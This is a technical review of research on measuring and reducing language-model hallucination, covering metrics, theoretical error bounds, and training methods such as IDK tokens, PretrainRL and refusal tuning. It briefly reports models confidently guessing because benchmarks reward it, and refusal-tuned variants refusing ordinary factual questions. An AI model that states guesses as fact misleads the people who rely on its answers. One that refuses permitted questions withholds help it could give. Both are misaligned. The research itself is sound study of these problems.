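# Methods for reducing hallucination in language models during training and generation

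## What a hallucination is, how it is counted, and where it comes from

A large language model is a program that generates text, and its false sentences read as smoothly as its true ones. A hallucination is text that a model presents as correct but that is false or not supported by its source document. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. When asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Three popular chatbots each gave the wrong title and year for his doctoral dissertation. Methods for reducing such errors apply at every stage, from choosing the text a model learns from to correcting a finished draft.

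"Hallucination" has no settled definition. In older research on translation and summarization it meant output that departed from the source text, and researchers extended it to errors about the world as general-purpose models spread. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited papers from five major conferences with "hallucination" in the title. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error, and most did not distinguish a falsehood stated flatly from a wrong answer that the model had hedged. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought that researchers should make that distinction and 4 said they had done so. Error rates from different papers therefore often measure different things.

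### Factuality and faithfulness

A statement is factual if it agrees with the world, and faithful if it agrees with the document, table or image that the user supplied. Factuality and faithfulness usually go together, but they can conflict. Suppose a user pastes in an old newspaper article that names David Stern as commissioner of the NBA, the American basketball league, and asks who the commissioner is. The answer "David Stern" is faithful to the article but false, because Adam Silver has since taken over the post, while "Adam Silver" is true but unfaithful. Which answer counts as the error depends on the task, since a summary of the article should name Stern and a letter to the league should name Silver.

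In *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) illustrate self-contradiction with an answer about the same two men that introduces Silver as commissioner but ends by discussing Stern's conduct. They also count any factual claim that nobody can verify as a hallucination, though they concede that others disagree.

### How developers build a model

In pretraining, a network with billions of adjustable numbers (its weights) processes a huge amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the network gives a higher probability to the token, a word or piece of a word, that comes next. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Its parametric knowledge is what it can recall from its weights, without looking anything up. Researchers call all training after pretraining post-training. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of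 chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. When someone uses the model, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, often partly at random (sampling), adds it to the text and repeats the process. Nothing in this process checks the text against facts about the world unless a developer adds a step that does, such as a web search.

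### Counting errors in short answers

A model can answer a short factual question correctly, answer it wrongly, or abstain, for instance by saying "I don't know". Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right, and coverage is the share that it attempts. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) recommend also reporting attempted accuracy, the share of attempted questions that the model gets right. Given 100 questions, a model that attempts all of them and gets 40 right has an accuracy of 40% and 60 wrong answers. A model that attempts 50 and gets 35 right has a lower accuracy, 35%, but an attempted accuracy of 70% and 15 wrong answers.

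On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini looked more accurate than a smaller GPT-5 model, according to IBM's online magazine, Think. But o4-mini was wrong 75% of the time, while the GPT-5 model abstained more and made fewer mistakes.

The choice of questions matters too. TruthfulQA, a widely used test by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans, covers topics on which many people hold false beliefs, so a model that imitates common human writing will tend to repeat them. Yona and colleagues warn that tests of misconceptions, like tests of well-known facts, can hide how badly models do on obscure facts. They prefer questions such as which American television station first showed the Canadian series *To Serve and Protect*. A model may score better on TruthfulQA because it has stopped repeating myths, even if it recalls rare facts no better than before.

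### Counting errors in long answers

A biography or an explanation usually contains both correct and incorrect statements. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FActScore* that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. They therefore split each answer into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information. "Born in Warsaw, she won two Nobel Prizes" contains two such claims. A checker compares each claim with a trusted source, and the answer's factual precision is the share of its claims that the source supports. A model's FActScore is its average factual precision across all prompts except those it declines to answer.

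Min and colleagues asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people and paid annotators to check the claims against Wikipedia. On average, Wikipedia supported 42.5% of the claims in InstructGPT's biographies, 58.3% in ChatGPT's and 71.5% in those from PerplexityAI, which had a search engine. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people became rarer in pretraining text, and all three systems were less accurate late in a biography than early on. Because human checking cost $4 per biography, the team also built an automatic version, in which one language model splits the text into claims and another judges each one. In the best variants, the judging model also receives passages retrieved from Wikipedia.

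Biographies are unusually dense with checkable facts. Most long answers also contain advice, opinions and hypothetical examples, which FActScore would extract and mark as unsupported. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, designed a metric that extracts only verifiable claims, uses each one as a Google query, and has a model judge whether up to ten search results support it. VeriScore remains in use, both as a yardstick and as a training reward; *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs it with GPT-5 as the underlying model. (For image descriptions, researchers use separate measures of invented objects, CHAIR and POPE.)

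Precision alone has an obvious loophole, since a model that writes one safe sentence scores 100%. VeriScore closes it with a measure called F1@K, which Song and colleagues took from an earlier checker, SAFE. Let *n* be the number of claims in an answer and *S* the number that the evidence supports. Then

precision P = S / n

recall R = S / K, with a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S is 0

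*K* is the number of supported claims an answer needs for full recall. Song and colleagues set it for each kind of question to the median number of claims in all the tested models' answers. This was 26 for biographies and 21 for ELI5, a collection of questions from a Reddit forum for lay explanations. With *K* = 21, two hypothetical answers to the same question would score as follows.

| Answer | Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall | F1@21 |
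|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 7 | 7 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Long | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The long answer scores much higher on F1@K, even though it contains nine unsupported claims and the short one contains none. Song and colleagues acknowledge that F1@K favours length and say it is debatable whether longer answers are better. Training a model to give shorter answers can therefore raise precision and lower F1@K, while training it to give longer ones can lower precision and raise F1@K without removing any errors. For this reason, Min and colleagues advise reporting the abstention rate and the number of claims alongside precision.

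Automatic claim extraction seems fairly dependable. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors read 410 extracted claims and found only one that misstated the original answer. Checking the claims is less dependable, partly because an "unsupported" claim is not necessarily false. In Song and colleagues' human check of 320 claims, search results contradicted 9 and left 135 undecided. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) also points out that a checker that takes claims one at a time can give a score of 100% to a paragraph that combines facts about different people with the same name.

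### Why pretraining produces errors

A model can learn to spell from regularities in its training text, but no regularity connects a person's name with a birthday. If the text doesn't include the date, the model cannot have learned it. Kalai and colleagues use this observation to derive a lower bound on a base model's error rate.

They compare generating statements with judging them. In the judging task, which they call Is-It-Valid, half the statements come from the training text (all true, by assumption) and half are random picks from the plausible falsehoods. Any language model can serve as the judge: it accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods, and otherwise rejects it. Bad judging then implies bad generation. If the judge accepts a falsehood, the model by construction generates that falsehood with a probability above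 1/|E|. If the judge rejects many truths, a calibrated model must put an equal share of its own output on rejected statements, and the true ones among them are too few and too improbable to fill that share, so falsehoods fill most of it. Adding up both kinds of mistake gives

generation error rate ≥ 2 × (Is-It-Valid error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures miscalibration. For a birthday, |V|/|E| is tiny, since there are 364 wrong dates and one right one.

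How many such facts are missing? The authors borrow an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If many items in a sample turn up exactly once, many others have probably not turned up at all, and the share of one-time items estimates the probability that the next item will be new. Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, they expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The full theorem is a little weaker than the slogan. For birthdays it guarantees, with 99% probability, an error rate of at least

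singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where *N* is the number of training examples. With a singleton rate of 20% and δ at zero, this works out at about 8% for a million examples and 18% for a hundred million. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had proved a similar bound for a simpler setting without questions or abstentions.

The argument rests on several assumptions. It assumes that the training text contains no errors, which makes the bound conservative, since real text contains falsehoods that a model can copy. The singleton theorem also assumes that facts are random and independent, so that knowing one doesn't help predict another. This fits birthdays much better than capital cities or chemical properties. Most importantly, the bound is informative only if δ is small. Calibration usually means that answers given with 70% confidence are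 right 70% of the time, but a small δ requires only a weaker match at a single threshold. Pretraining pushes a model towards this match, because whenever there is a mismatch, simply rescaling the probabilities would improve the model's predictions. Post-training can break the match. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, and note that a program with a fixed database of answers, a calculator and "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate.

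ChatGPT's fall from 80% to 16% on rarer people fits this account, although other mechanisms could also explain it. Some errors have causes other than missing knowledge. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, got it right by spelling the word out. Kim and colleagues propose distinguishing the two kinds of error by asking the question again in about ten different wordings. A right answer to any of them shows that the model can access the knowledge. If every answer is wrong, the knowledge is probably absent or inaccessible. When they re-evaluated 14 methods on two models, the methods worked far better on errors that rewording could fix.

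### Why errors survive later training

Post-training removes some of these errors, notably popular misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of what remains to the way developers grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns zero, so guessing always has the higher expected score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. Web search does not remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still has the higher expected score when the search finds nothing useful. They propose subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question.

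This half of the argument assumes that developers train and select models for such scores, which is plausible given how prominently they advertise them. The 2025 paper supports it with logic and a survey of benchmarks, but has no training experiment measuring how much hallucination the grading causes. A peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, appeared in *Nature* in May 2026.

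Yona and colleagues argue that most progress on factual questions has come from storing more facts in models, and little from models getting better at recognizing which facts they lack. They conjecture that a model may not have enough information to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. If so, penalizing errors would still reduce hallucinations, but the model would also withhold many correct answers.

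## Changing what a model learns in pretraining

Kalai and colleagues' bound ties a base model's errors to facts that appear once or never in its training text. Developers can address that cause directly by choosing different text, restating facts, labeling the text with its subject or source, or changing the loss, which is the number that training reduces. The usual loss is small when the model gave a high probability to the token that came next. Pretraining a large model from scratch is very expensive, so many of the experiments below start with a finished base model and continue its pretraining.

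### Labelling the text

Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, found that training on more reliable text does almost nothing by itself to reduce hallucination. They gave a model with 1.3 billion weights true sentences to continue, then measured the share of named entities, such as people and places, in the continuations that did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. This share was 52.4% before further training on Wikipedia and 52.5% after.

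Lee and colleagues attribute some errors to the way training software splits documents into chunks. A chunk of the article about Barack Obama may say that "he" was a senator from Illinois without giving his name, so the model can attach the fact to the wrong person. They therefore put the article's title in front of each sentence, which cut the error rate to 34.4%. They also set the loss to zero for the first half of every sentence to concentrate training on the endings. For example, "Samuel Witwer's father is" cannot be false on its own, but the model made the sentence false by ending it with "a Lutheran minister". This change brought the error rate down to 31.6%.

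On a model with 530 billion weights, the two changes together cut the error rate from 33.3% to 18.3%. Adding factual-nucleus sampling, a decoding method from the same paper, cut it to 14.5%. But the text became less varied. A score for distinct four-word sequences fell from 0.90 to 0.68 with the training changes, and to 0.33 with factual-nucleus sampling added.

The error measure probably overstates the benefit of the title prefix, because a name counts as correct if it appears anywhere in the article, even when the sentence is false. A prefix that merely keeps the model on topic would therefore lower the measured error. A stricter measure is the share of continuations that follow from a Wikipedia sentence. For the smaller model, that share rose only from 2.9% to 4.2% with titles and to 7.6% with both changes.

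More recent work labels whole documents with their source. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), the website's domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, precedes each document for the first 90% of pretraining. The last 10% uses plain text, because a model that has seen only labelled documents does worse when the label is missing. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained with full web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to reach the same average score on nine tasks that a model trained without them reached after 100 billion. Labels for quality or topic made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) later found that quality labels do help if they are fine-grained, though combining them with web addresses brought no further gain. These results on learning speed and average task scores suggest that source labels are useful, but they don't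 establish that a model trained this way states fewer falsehoods.

### Restating facts in different ways

Repeating an article during pretraining, the simplest remedy when a model recalls it poorly, mostly teaches the model the article's wording. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes earlier experiments with artificial facts, in which a model could answer questions about a fact after fine-tuning only if the pretraining data phrased the fact in several ways.

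Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, let the model choose how to vary the text. They show it a document and ask for ways to study it, such as a timeline, a quiz or an analogy. The model then carries out each suggestion separately, and the resulting texts become its training data. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on 3,449 SimpleQA questions that have a Wikipedia article as a source. Each kind of generated text totaled about four billion words.

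| Training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 7.4% |
| Original articles, repeated | 15.9% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% |
| Active Reading | 66.3% |

The base model scored 65.9% when it had the right article in its prompt, so on this test Active Reading worked as well as giving the model the article. Lin and colleagues checked whether the Active Reading texts did better because they contained more of the answers, but found that the generated questions and answers contained slightly more. They attribute the advantage to the greater variety of the Active Reading texts.

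Those models were trained on only about 0.1% of Wikipedia, the articles behind the test questions. Accuracy dropped substantially when the team added four or sixteen times as many articles. It recovered after they raised the learning rate thirtyfold and mixed in much more ordinary pretraining text, though they do not know why the ordinary text helps. They then applied the method to all six million articles. The resulting model, WikiExpert-8B, answered 23.5% of SimpleQA correctly, up from 7.3% and ahead of a Llama model fifty times its size (17.1%). On TriviaQA, whose questions are less obscure, it improved only from 64.3% to 68.5%. The 66% figure therefore describes a model trained for a particular test, and 23.5% is the better guide to how much restatement helps a general model.

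How often each fact appears matters as well as how it is worded. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models on biographies of invented people and tested them on phrasings they had not seen for that person. The models first learned general statistics, such as which birthplaces are common. Their performance then stayed flat for a long period while they developed the internal mechanism for looking up a name, and only afterwards did they begin to store facts about individuals. This flat period lasted longer when there were more people. Showing some people more often than others shortened it, but equal exposure worked better once the models were storing facts. Training on a subset of people first and then on everyone left the model with more knowledge than equal exposure throughout.

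### Rewarding an admission of ignorance

None of these methods gives a model a way to decline. The usual loss always asks for the token that came next, even if the model has no basis for predicting it. Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, added a token to the vocabulary, IDK, and changed the loss so that part of the reward goes to this token whenever the model's top prediction is wrong. The target for each prediction becomes

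target = (1 − u) × correct token + u × IDK

u = ½ × (1 − p(correct token) / p(top token))

where *p* is the probability that the model gives a token. Suppose the text is "Paris is the capital of" and the model gives "Germany" a probability of 0.4 and "France" 0.1. Then *u* is 0.375, and training pulls the model towards 62.5% "France" and 37.5% IDK. If "France" is already the top prediction, *u* is zero and an extra term, −log(1 − p(IDK)), penalizes any probability on IDK. The factor of ½ ensures that IDK never becomes a better answer than the truth. Without these two safeguards, the model learned to predict IDK for almost everything.

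The method needs only ordinary text, with no labelled questions. Cohen and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on a billion tokens of such text and tested the model on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure people, places and works. The results below, per 100 questions, are calculated from their precision and recall figures. The two middle rows are ways of abstaining that need no training. In the first, the model answers only if the first token's probability exceeds a threshold. In the second, it samples several answers and replies only if more than half of them agree in meaning.

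| Method | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 35.5 | 64.5 | 0 |
| Probability threshold | 20.6 | 11.3 | 68.1 |
| Agreement among samples | 20.4 | 9.3 | 70.3 |
| IDK token | 20.5 | 5.7 | 73.8 |

Almost all the wrong answers disappeared, along with two-fifths of the right ones. The tradeoff was much better on TriviaQA, where wrong answers fell from 48 to about 20 per 100 and right answers stayed at 52. Sampling achieved most of the benefit on PopQA without retraining, but it requires extra computation for every question.

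The method failed on the two smallest models tested, which had 70 million and 160 million parameters. It also suits short answers better than long ones, because IDK is likely to appear somewhere in a long text. For their summarization tests, Cohen and colleagues had the software ignore it.

### Pushing down likely falsehoods

Two proposals from 2026 bring techniques from later stages of training into pretraining. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), a fully trained model reads each pretraining document in pieces. It rewrites the next passage, then judges its rewrite, the original and several attempts by the model in training for quality, safety and hallucination. Reinforcement learning favours the better candidates. One weakness is that the judge may have the same gaps in knowledge that it is supposed to correct.

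Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) start *PretrainRL* from the view that frequent facts crowd out rare ones. Suppose the training text contains a thousand statements that brand A's shoes are red and one that brand B's are blue. The model can do well on the usual loss by learning that shoes are red and ignoring the brand. Asked about brand B, it then gives "red" a high probability and "blue" a low one. Continued training on the rare fact raises the probability of "blue" but doesn't specifically lower that of "red".

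PretrainRL therefore looks for the falsehoods first. For each type of question, such as "Who was the composer of …?", the team runs beam search, which keeps many of the most probable continuations at each step instead of just one. The 20 answers that the model produces most often form a pool. Each training question then gets five wrong answers drawn at random from the pool, and each is paired with the correct one. Training on the pairs uses DPO, a preference-optimization algorithm, whose loss is

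L_DPO = −log σ( β log [π(true)/π₀(true)] − β log [π(false)/π₀(false)] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, π₀ is the probability that a frozen copy of the original model gives it, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β (0.1 in these experiments) sets the strength. The loss falls whenever the gap between truth and falsehood widens. When the truth starts with a very low probability, though, DPO tends to widen the gap by pushing the falsehood down further, without raising the truth. So Liu and colleagues add the ordinary next-token loss on the question and its correct answer:

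L_CT = −Σ log π(token | preceding tokens)

L = L_DPO + λ L_CT

where λ weights the second part. The results for Qwen3-8B on PopQA bear out the need for both.

| Training | Accuracy | Hit ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 16.3% | 37.1% |
| DPO loss alone | 13.1% | 22.2% |
| Next-token loss alone (continued training) | 38.5% | 69.2% |
| Both (PretrainRL) | 48.6% | 74.9% |

The last column, which Liu and colleagues abbreviate to "HR", is the share of questions for which at least one of 50 beam-search candidates is correct, so higher is better. The abbreviation is easy to misread as "hallucination rate".

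The larger problem is that the tested facts were in the training set. Liu and colleagues trained the model three times over on about 13,000 PopQA questions with their correct answers, then tested it on PopQA. They describe no held-out portion, and the test set of 12,518 questions is about as large as the training set. The rise from 16.3% to 48.6% therefore shows how well the model memorized answers it was given in the same question format. It is not evidence that the model became more accurate about anything else. Even after training on the answers, the model got more than half of the questions wrong.

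The comparison between 38.5% and 48.6% is fairer, since both models saw the same correct answers. It suggests that suppressing falsehoods helps memorization when the falsehoods come from the model's own output. When they were chosen by popularity instead, accuracy was 35.5%, lower than with continued training alone. But the continued-training baseline may be weak. On Llama3-8B, continued training on the correct answers lowered PopQA accuracy from 23.7% to 13.4%, which suggests that the shared settings did not suit this baseline.

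Liu and colleagues report no noticeable decline in general ability, but the smaller Qwen3-4B's score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 71.8% to 66.1%. The diagnosis also needs qualifying, because Zucchet and colleagues found that a moderately uneven distribution can speed up the learning of facts.

### Do these methods teach a model what it lacks?

Liu and colleagues say that teaching a model to answer "I don't know" only hides hallucinations. Yona and colleagues worry instead that storing more facts leaves a model no better at recognizing the ones it lacks. PretrainRL is open to that objection because its loss compares true answers with false ones and never rewards abstaining, and its tests include no questions that the model should decline. Lin and colleagues also report only accuracy, so it is unclear how often WikiExpert gave a false answer, rather than none, to the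 SimpleQA questions it missed. They do note that their weaker intermediate models gave plausible wrong answers. When asked who won a particular award in 2010, one of these models named Geoffrey Hinton, who had won it in another year.

Each fact that a model learns removes a possible error, so the objection is about questions beyond those facts. The most direct evidence is the experiment on invented people. As soon as the models began to recall the people in their training text, they also began to give confident, wrong details about people they had never encountered. However, they were less confident about these strangers than about people they had trained on, so their confidence partly indicated who was missing from the training text. Most of these models had only around 44 million weights, and the effect may differ at full scale.

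*Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) tests the same point in fine-tuning. Training models to abstain where their own token probabilities were low reduced hallucination, while training them on the same hard questions without abstaining did not. The abstaining models still missed errors they made with high confidence and still did poorly on rare entities.

Continued pretraining with the IDK token can teach a model to decline to answer, but the extra training adds no knowledge. Mistral-7B scored 35.5% on PopQA before training on the same text with the ordinary loss, and 35.2% after. Cohen and colleagues suggest using their loss in pretraining from scratch, when a model is still acquiring its facts, but they have not tried it.

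## Fine-tuning on chosen data and on factual preferences

People or other models write many of the answers in fine-tuning data, and some of those answers contain facts the base model never learned. Training on these answers can make the model worse at recalling what it already knew, even if it also fills some gaps in the model's knowledge.

### Unknown facts in the training data

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, and short questions such as "Where is Paris located?". To test which questions the model could already answer, they put each one into ten different prompts and collected 17 answers per prompt, the model's top choice and 16 random samples. They classed a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, which happened for 36% of the questions. They then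 fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts and tested the resulting models on other questions.

The models learned the known examples quickly and the unknown ones slowly. Accuracy on new questions usually peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when a model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. From then on, accuracy fell as the model memorized more unknown facts. A linear formula fits the results well:

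test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

Here *K* is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and *U* is the same share for unknown facts. The damage was greatest in a model trained only on unknown facts. That model's accuracy on questions the base model had always answered correctly fell from 95.6% at the peak to 55.8% after 50 passes.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which ends training when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaks. When half the examples were unknown to the model, accuracy was 43.0% at that point and 38.8% after 50 passes through the data. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference to a model that stopped early, but it prevented most of the later decline. Filtering is therefore more useful when the training data covers many tasks on which accuracy peaks at different times. However, filtering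 too strictly can lower accuracy. Training only on facts that the model always recalled gave 40.5% accuracy, compared with 43.6% for facts that it recalled with some prompts and not others.

### Protecting the facts a model already has

Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, 2026) reproduced the effect on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, open models with up to eight billion weights. They count an answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning. When they trained the smallest model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, its accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed level.

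They propose one remedy for developers who don't need the model to learn new facts and another for those who do. The first is to update only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, and to freeze the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The second is self-distillation. The model trains on known facts for one pass, and the developer saves a frozen copy as a "teacher". Training then continues on all the data with the loss

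L = L_task + λ × KL(teacher ‖ model)

where L_task is the usual next-token loss, the KL term measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from the teacher's, and λ (1 in these experiments) sets the strength of the penalty.

| Training method | New facts learned | Accuracy on old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, known facts only | none offered | 95.8% |
| Ordinary, with unknown facts | 94.6% | 78.0% |
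| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation | within 1.5 points of ordinary | about 91% |

Yona and colleagues class this work and the 2024 study as data filtering and regularization (penalties that limit how training changes a model). The kind of penalty affects how well the model retains old facts. Kaplan and colleagues also tried several methods that restrict changes to the weights themselves, and these left accuracy on old facts between 78% and 84%.

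The loss was much smaller with realistic data. The team fine-tuned the same small model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on known facts from 82.0% to 79.5%, while self-distillation raised it to 85.2% and attention-only training raised it to 86.0%. Attention-only training improved the model's answers to instructions slightly less. The loss from fine-tuning on ordinary instructions is therefore likely to be nearer to 3 points than to 15, at least for a model of this size.

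To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model invented facts about places, some with names resembling those of real cities, such as "Bergadena", and others with random codes for names, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Accuracy on real cities dropped by 39 points after training on a million facts about city-like names, but by at most 4 after a million facts about codes. The likely mechanism is interference between similar internal vectors. When training links Bergadena to Greece, it also pushes the model towards "Greece" for every other name, in proportion to how closely that name's vector resembles Bergadena's. The vectors for real cities such as Milan are similar enough for this push to make the model hallucinate about them.

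Gekhman and colleagues had concluded instead that the model was learning to answer without knowledge, because they found that training on unknown facts of one kind, such as locations, also lowered accuracy on unrelated kinds of question, such as who founded a company. The random codes reward answering without knowledge just as much and did little harm, which is evidence against this being the whole explanation. But that experiment covered only cities and countries, and it tested only facts the model already knew. A habit of guessing could still affect questions whose answers the model never knew. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work in which fine-tuned models answered unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers to unfamiliar training examples.

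### Training a model on its own answers

If training on unfamiliar facts causes hallucination, an accurate encyclopedia article about a person could be worse training material than the model's own, partly wrong account. Newman and colleagues tested this idea in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), using three chat models with about seven billion parameters each. They sampled ten answers to each prompt, split the answers into atomic claims and deleted the doubtful ones. Another model combined the remaining claims into a new text for training. If no claims remained, the training answer was a refusal.

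The team compared two ways of finding doubtful claims. In one, a checking model compared each claim with a Wikipedia article. In the other, a simple classifier called a probe used the model's hidden states (the vectors it computes while processing the claim) to predict whether the claim was supported. The results for biographies by Mistral-7B were as follows.

| Fine-tuning text | Factual precision | Claims per answer | Refusals |
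|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Wikipedia, filtered by the probe | 66.9% | 10.6 | 32.2% |
| Own answers, trimmed at random | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Own answers, checked against Wikipedia | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Own answers, filtered by the probe | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

Fine-tuning on the model's own answers, filtered by the probe, gave the highest precision for all three models and all three subjects (biographies, plots and medical terms). Precision was at most about 8 points higher than with answers checked against Wikipedia, and only 0.1 points higher for Llama-2 on plots. The probe gave better results even though it left more errors in the training text. Newman and colleagues suggest that it removes claims in which the model has low confidence, whether or not they are true, so the model is trained less often to state facts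 it hasn't learned. In line with this, the probe's advantage was generally largest for names that were rare in a large collection of pretraining text.

Much of the improvement came from shorter answers. Trimming claims at random raised precision from 29.6% to 53.4%, about half the total gain. Random trimming still benefited indirectly from the filters, because the team cut each text to the smallest number of claims that any of the methods kept. People the model knew little about therefore still got short texts or refusals. Multiplying the averages suggests that a typical biography went from about 19 supported and 44 unsupported claims to 8 supported and 2 or 3 unsupported ones. The model also refused to write more than a quarter of the biographies.

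The filter relies partly on outside evidence, not only on "the model's own judgment", because the probe learned from the Wikipedia checker's verdicts on a separate set of topics (250 people in the case of biographies). The probe also tended to prefer vaguer claims. If the model confidently holds a false belief, the probe will probably let it through, and training will then reinforce it. In a field the model knows nothing about, the method can only teach it to refuse. Newman and colleagues add that if a model knows less about people of some genders or races, it might learn to refuse their biographies more often.

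### Teaching a model to refuse

A developer can use the facts that a model lacks to teach it to express doubt, instead of discarding them. The best-known method is *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023). The model first answers every training question once, and the developer sorts the questions by whether the answer was right. The developer then takes each question with its correct answer and adds a follow-up asking whether the model is sure. The training text ends with "I am sure" if the model's own answer was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong. When the model is in use, the software asks the same follow-up after each answer.

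This version keeps the correct answers to the unknown questions, so the model still trains on unfamiliar facts, but only for one pass. A common variant replaces those answers with "I don't know". *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) uses this variant and describes R-Tuning as broadly adopted.

Zhang and colleagues measured average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its right answers than its wrong ones. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, R-Tuning raised LLaMA-13B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 51.9 to 68.9. Results were mixed on subjects absent from training. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, LLaMA-13B's score rose from 64.1 to 77.3, but the smaller LLaMA-7B's fell from 78.1 to 74.6.

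In *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue that a model fine-tuned to refuse learns only when a refusal sounds appropriate, rather than where its knowledge ends. They trained a Gemma model in the style of R-Tuning and report an abstention precision of 56.7%, which they call barely better than chance. This is weak evidence, because the paper promotes a rival system and the chance level depends on how many of the questions call for a refusal.

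Gekhman and colleagues' data suggest, by contrast, that the model learns more than a phrase. They relabelled the unknown half of a training set with "I don't know" and stopped training early. For every 100 test questions, the ordinary model got 43 right and 57 wrong, while the relabelled model got about 36 right and 22 wrong, and declined 41. If the two models otherwise recalled the same facts, about five in six refusals replaced a wrong answer. Relabelling also prevented the overfitting, since accuracy on the attempted questions was still 61.8% after 50 passes through the training data. However, the test questions closely resembled the training questions.

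*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that refusal tuning often fails on hallucinations that draw on real knowledge of the subject, as when a model gives the city where a politician made her career as her birthplace. After tuning, the refusal rate for these errors was only 33%. The paper attributes this to the hidden states, which differ too much from subject to subject for the model to learn a common pattern. Refusal tuning may therefore teach a model to recognize unfamiliar subjects but not false statements about familiar ones.

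A model that refuses more questions will catch more unanswerable ones even if it chooses at random, so more refusals alone don't show better self-knowledge. In *Stick to What You Know* (2026), a variant called Recall Rewrite caught substantially more of the unanswerable questions in UnknownBench, a test built from false premises and invented concepts, but it also refused ordinary factual questions more often than the other variants did.

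The order in which models learn different kinds of refusal can also matter. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) taught models to decline both harmful requests and questions they could not answer. Teaching safety refusals first substantially reduced general ability and correct answers, while teaching them second preserved both.

### Learning from pairs of answers

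The methods so far train a model to copy chosen text. Preference optimization instead trains it on two answers to the same prompt, making the better one more likely relative to the worse one. The DPO loss, which the previous section gave for PretrainRL's true and false answers, applies to any pair of preferred and rejected answers.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the usual goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to maximize a reward *r* while paying a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the original model. The best possible model for this goal gives an answer *y* the probability

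π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where π₀ is again the frozen original's probability and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log [π(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z

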